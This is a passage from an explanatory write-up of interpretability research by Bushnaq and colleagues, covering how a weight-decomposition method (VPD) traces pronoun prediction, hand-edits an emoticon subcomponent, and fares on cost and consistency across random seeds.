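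Another query part responds to linking verbs such as "is" and "seems". It usually matters only if "it", "there" or "here" came earlier, because two key parts respond to those words. Together, the three parts distinguish "there is a problem" from "she is late", mostly within two heads. This detector is crude because a verb can also attend to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that these computations are distributed across heads, but this result may partly come from their method. If two heads respond to the same input direction v on the same tokens, their weights form a single rank-one matrix, and keeping them together incurs a smaller penalty than splitting them. VPD would then produce one subcomponent whether the heads share a mechanism or each have their own copy.

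### Why the model predicts "her"

The model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "The princess lost". To find out why, Bushnaq and colleagues searched for the smallest set of subcomponents that kept this prediction likely even under harmful removals. The search left 150 subcomponents, and the strongest influences on "her" came through two routes.

One route starts at "princess". Subcomponents in the first layer's MLP block respond to words associated with women (and to some unrelated contexts). The last layer's attention carries this information to "lost" through a general tendency to attend to the previous token, rather than through a mechanism specific to gender. Removing the subcomponent that writes the information at "lost" changed the top prediction to "his". The other route starts at the verb "lost" and passes through the third layer's MLP block, which makes a pronoun more likely.

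A second search, without any harmful or random removals, left only six subcomponents, which matched the two routes almost exactly. Those six alone gave "her" a probability of 0.895, higher than the full model did. But the probability fell below 0.0005 under harmful removals among the other subcomponents, so the six aren't the whole mechanism. They are enough to promote "her", but they don't suppress the parts of the model that promote other words.

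This is a problem for any study that identifies a circuit by finding a few sufficient parts. Similarly, the persona directions could produce misalignment without being necessary for it. Even the set of 150 is incomplete, because harmful removals lowered the probability from 0.586 to 0.443.

For a second prompt, "The prince lost", the model predicted "his", and 95 of the 150 subcomponents appeared again at the same positions. The smallest sufficient set again had six members, but the ones connected with "prince" were active in both male and female contexts. When Bushnaq and colleagues ran the princess prompt with only these six, the model predicted "his". They suggest that the model predicts "his" by default unless something marks the subject as female.

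### Editing one subcomponent by hand

If a subcomponent does one job, editing it should change how that job is done. Bushnaq and colleagues tested this on a subcomponent that is active on the first character of emoticons, such as the colon in ":)", but not on ordinary colons. Its vector v detects the start of an emoticon, and its vector u determines how the model responds. They replaced u with a multiple of the output direction for the letter "o" to make the model complete every emoticon as a surprised face.

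The manual edit worked, with some side effects on other text. The paper compares it with LoRA adapters trained to do the same thing while changing other predictions as little as possible. An adapter trained on only ten examples disturbed predictions around emoticons less than the manual edit did, but disturbed predictions on other text more. One trained on 947 examples disturbed both less than the manual edit did.

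Ordinary fine-tuning did better when it had enough examples. The comparison slightly favored fine-tuning, because the researchers used the subcomponent itself to find the training examples. But they also chose emoticons because a few subcomponents seemed to deal with nothing else, which favored VPD, and they describe the example as cherry-picked. The advantage of the manual edit is that one can say in advance what it will do and why.

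### Cost and uniqueness

Decomposing a model with 67 million weights, which is tiny by current standards, took a lot of computation. Based on the dimensions that Bushnaq and colleagues list, the network that predicts importance has about 540 million weights, eight times as many as the model it helps to explain, and it trained on about a quarter as many tokens. Since computation grows roughly with weights times tokens, training this network alone took about twice as much computation as training the original model. Bushnaq and colleagues hope to reduce the computation needed, for example by decomposing only what a model uses on a particular kind of text.

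It is also unclear whether a single correct decomposition exists. Bushnaq and colleagues repeated VPD with different random seeds and matched each subcomponent with the most similar one from another run. The average cosine similarity was 0.48 for the output vectors and 0.52 for the input vectors. For whole subcomponents it was only 0.28, because the two cosines multiply, as they do for per-example gradients. Untrained subcomponents scored 0.01, so the agreement is far above chance. But transcoders trained in the usual way scored higher, at 0.61 to 0.81, on the vectors they write to the model.

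They suggest that a network may have many equally faithful decompositions. If so, a finding such as the default "his" could still be correct if it appears in all of them, but finding a subcomponent in one run would not be enough to call it the mechanism for something. Repeating the princess analysis on a decomposition with a different seed would be a useful check.

The decomposition also doesn't explain how the subcomponents combine. The routes to "her" show which subcomponents influence which, but not the function that turns one subcomponent's activity into another's. An MLP block's neurons can mix the effects of many subcomponents in complicated ways. A rough measure suggests that most subcomponents interact strongly with only a few others, but Bushnaq and colleagues call this evidence very preliminary.

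They also propose using the subcomponents to interpret gradients. If G is the loss gradient for a layer, then u_cᵀGv_c measures how the loss would change if subcomponent c became slightly stronger. Each training step would become a list of already-described subcomponents to strengthen or weaken. The same could work for the weight changes made by fine-tuning. They haven't tried this yet, and one difficulty is that 10,000 subcomponents span at most 10,000 of the weights' 28 million dimensions. Training that builds something new could move the weights almost entirely outside that span, and the list would then miss almost all of the change.
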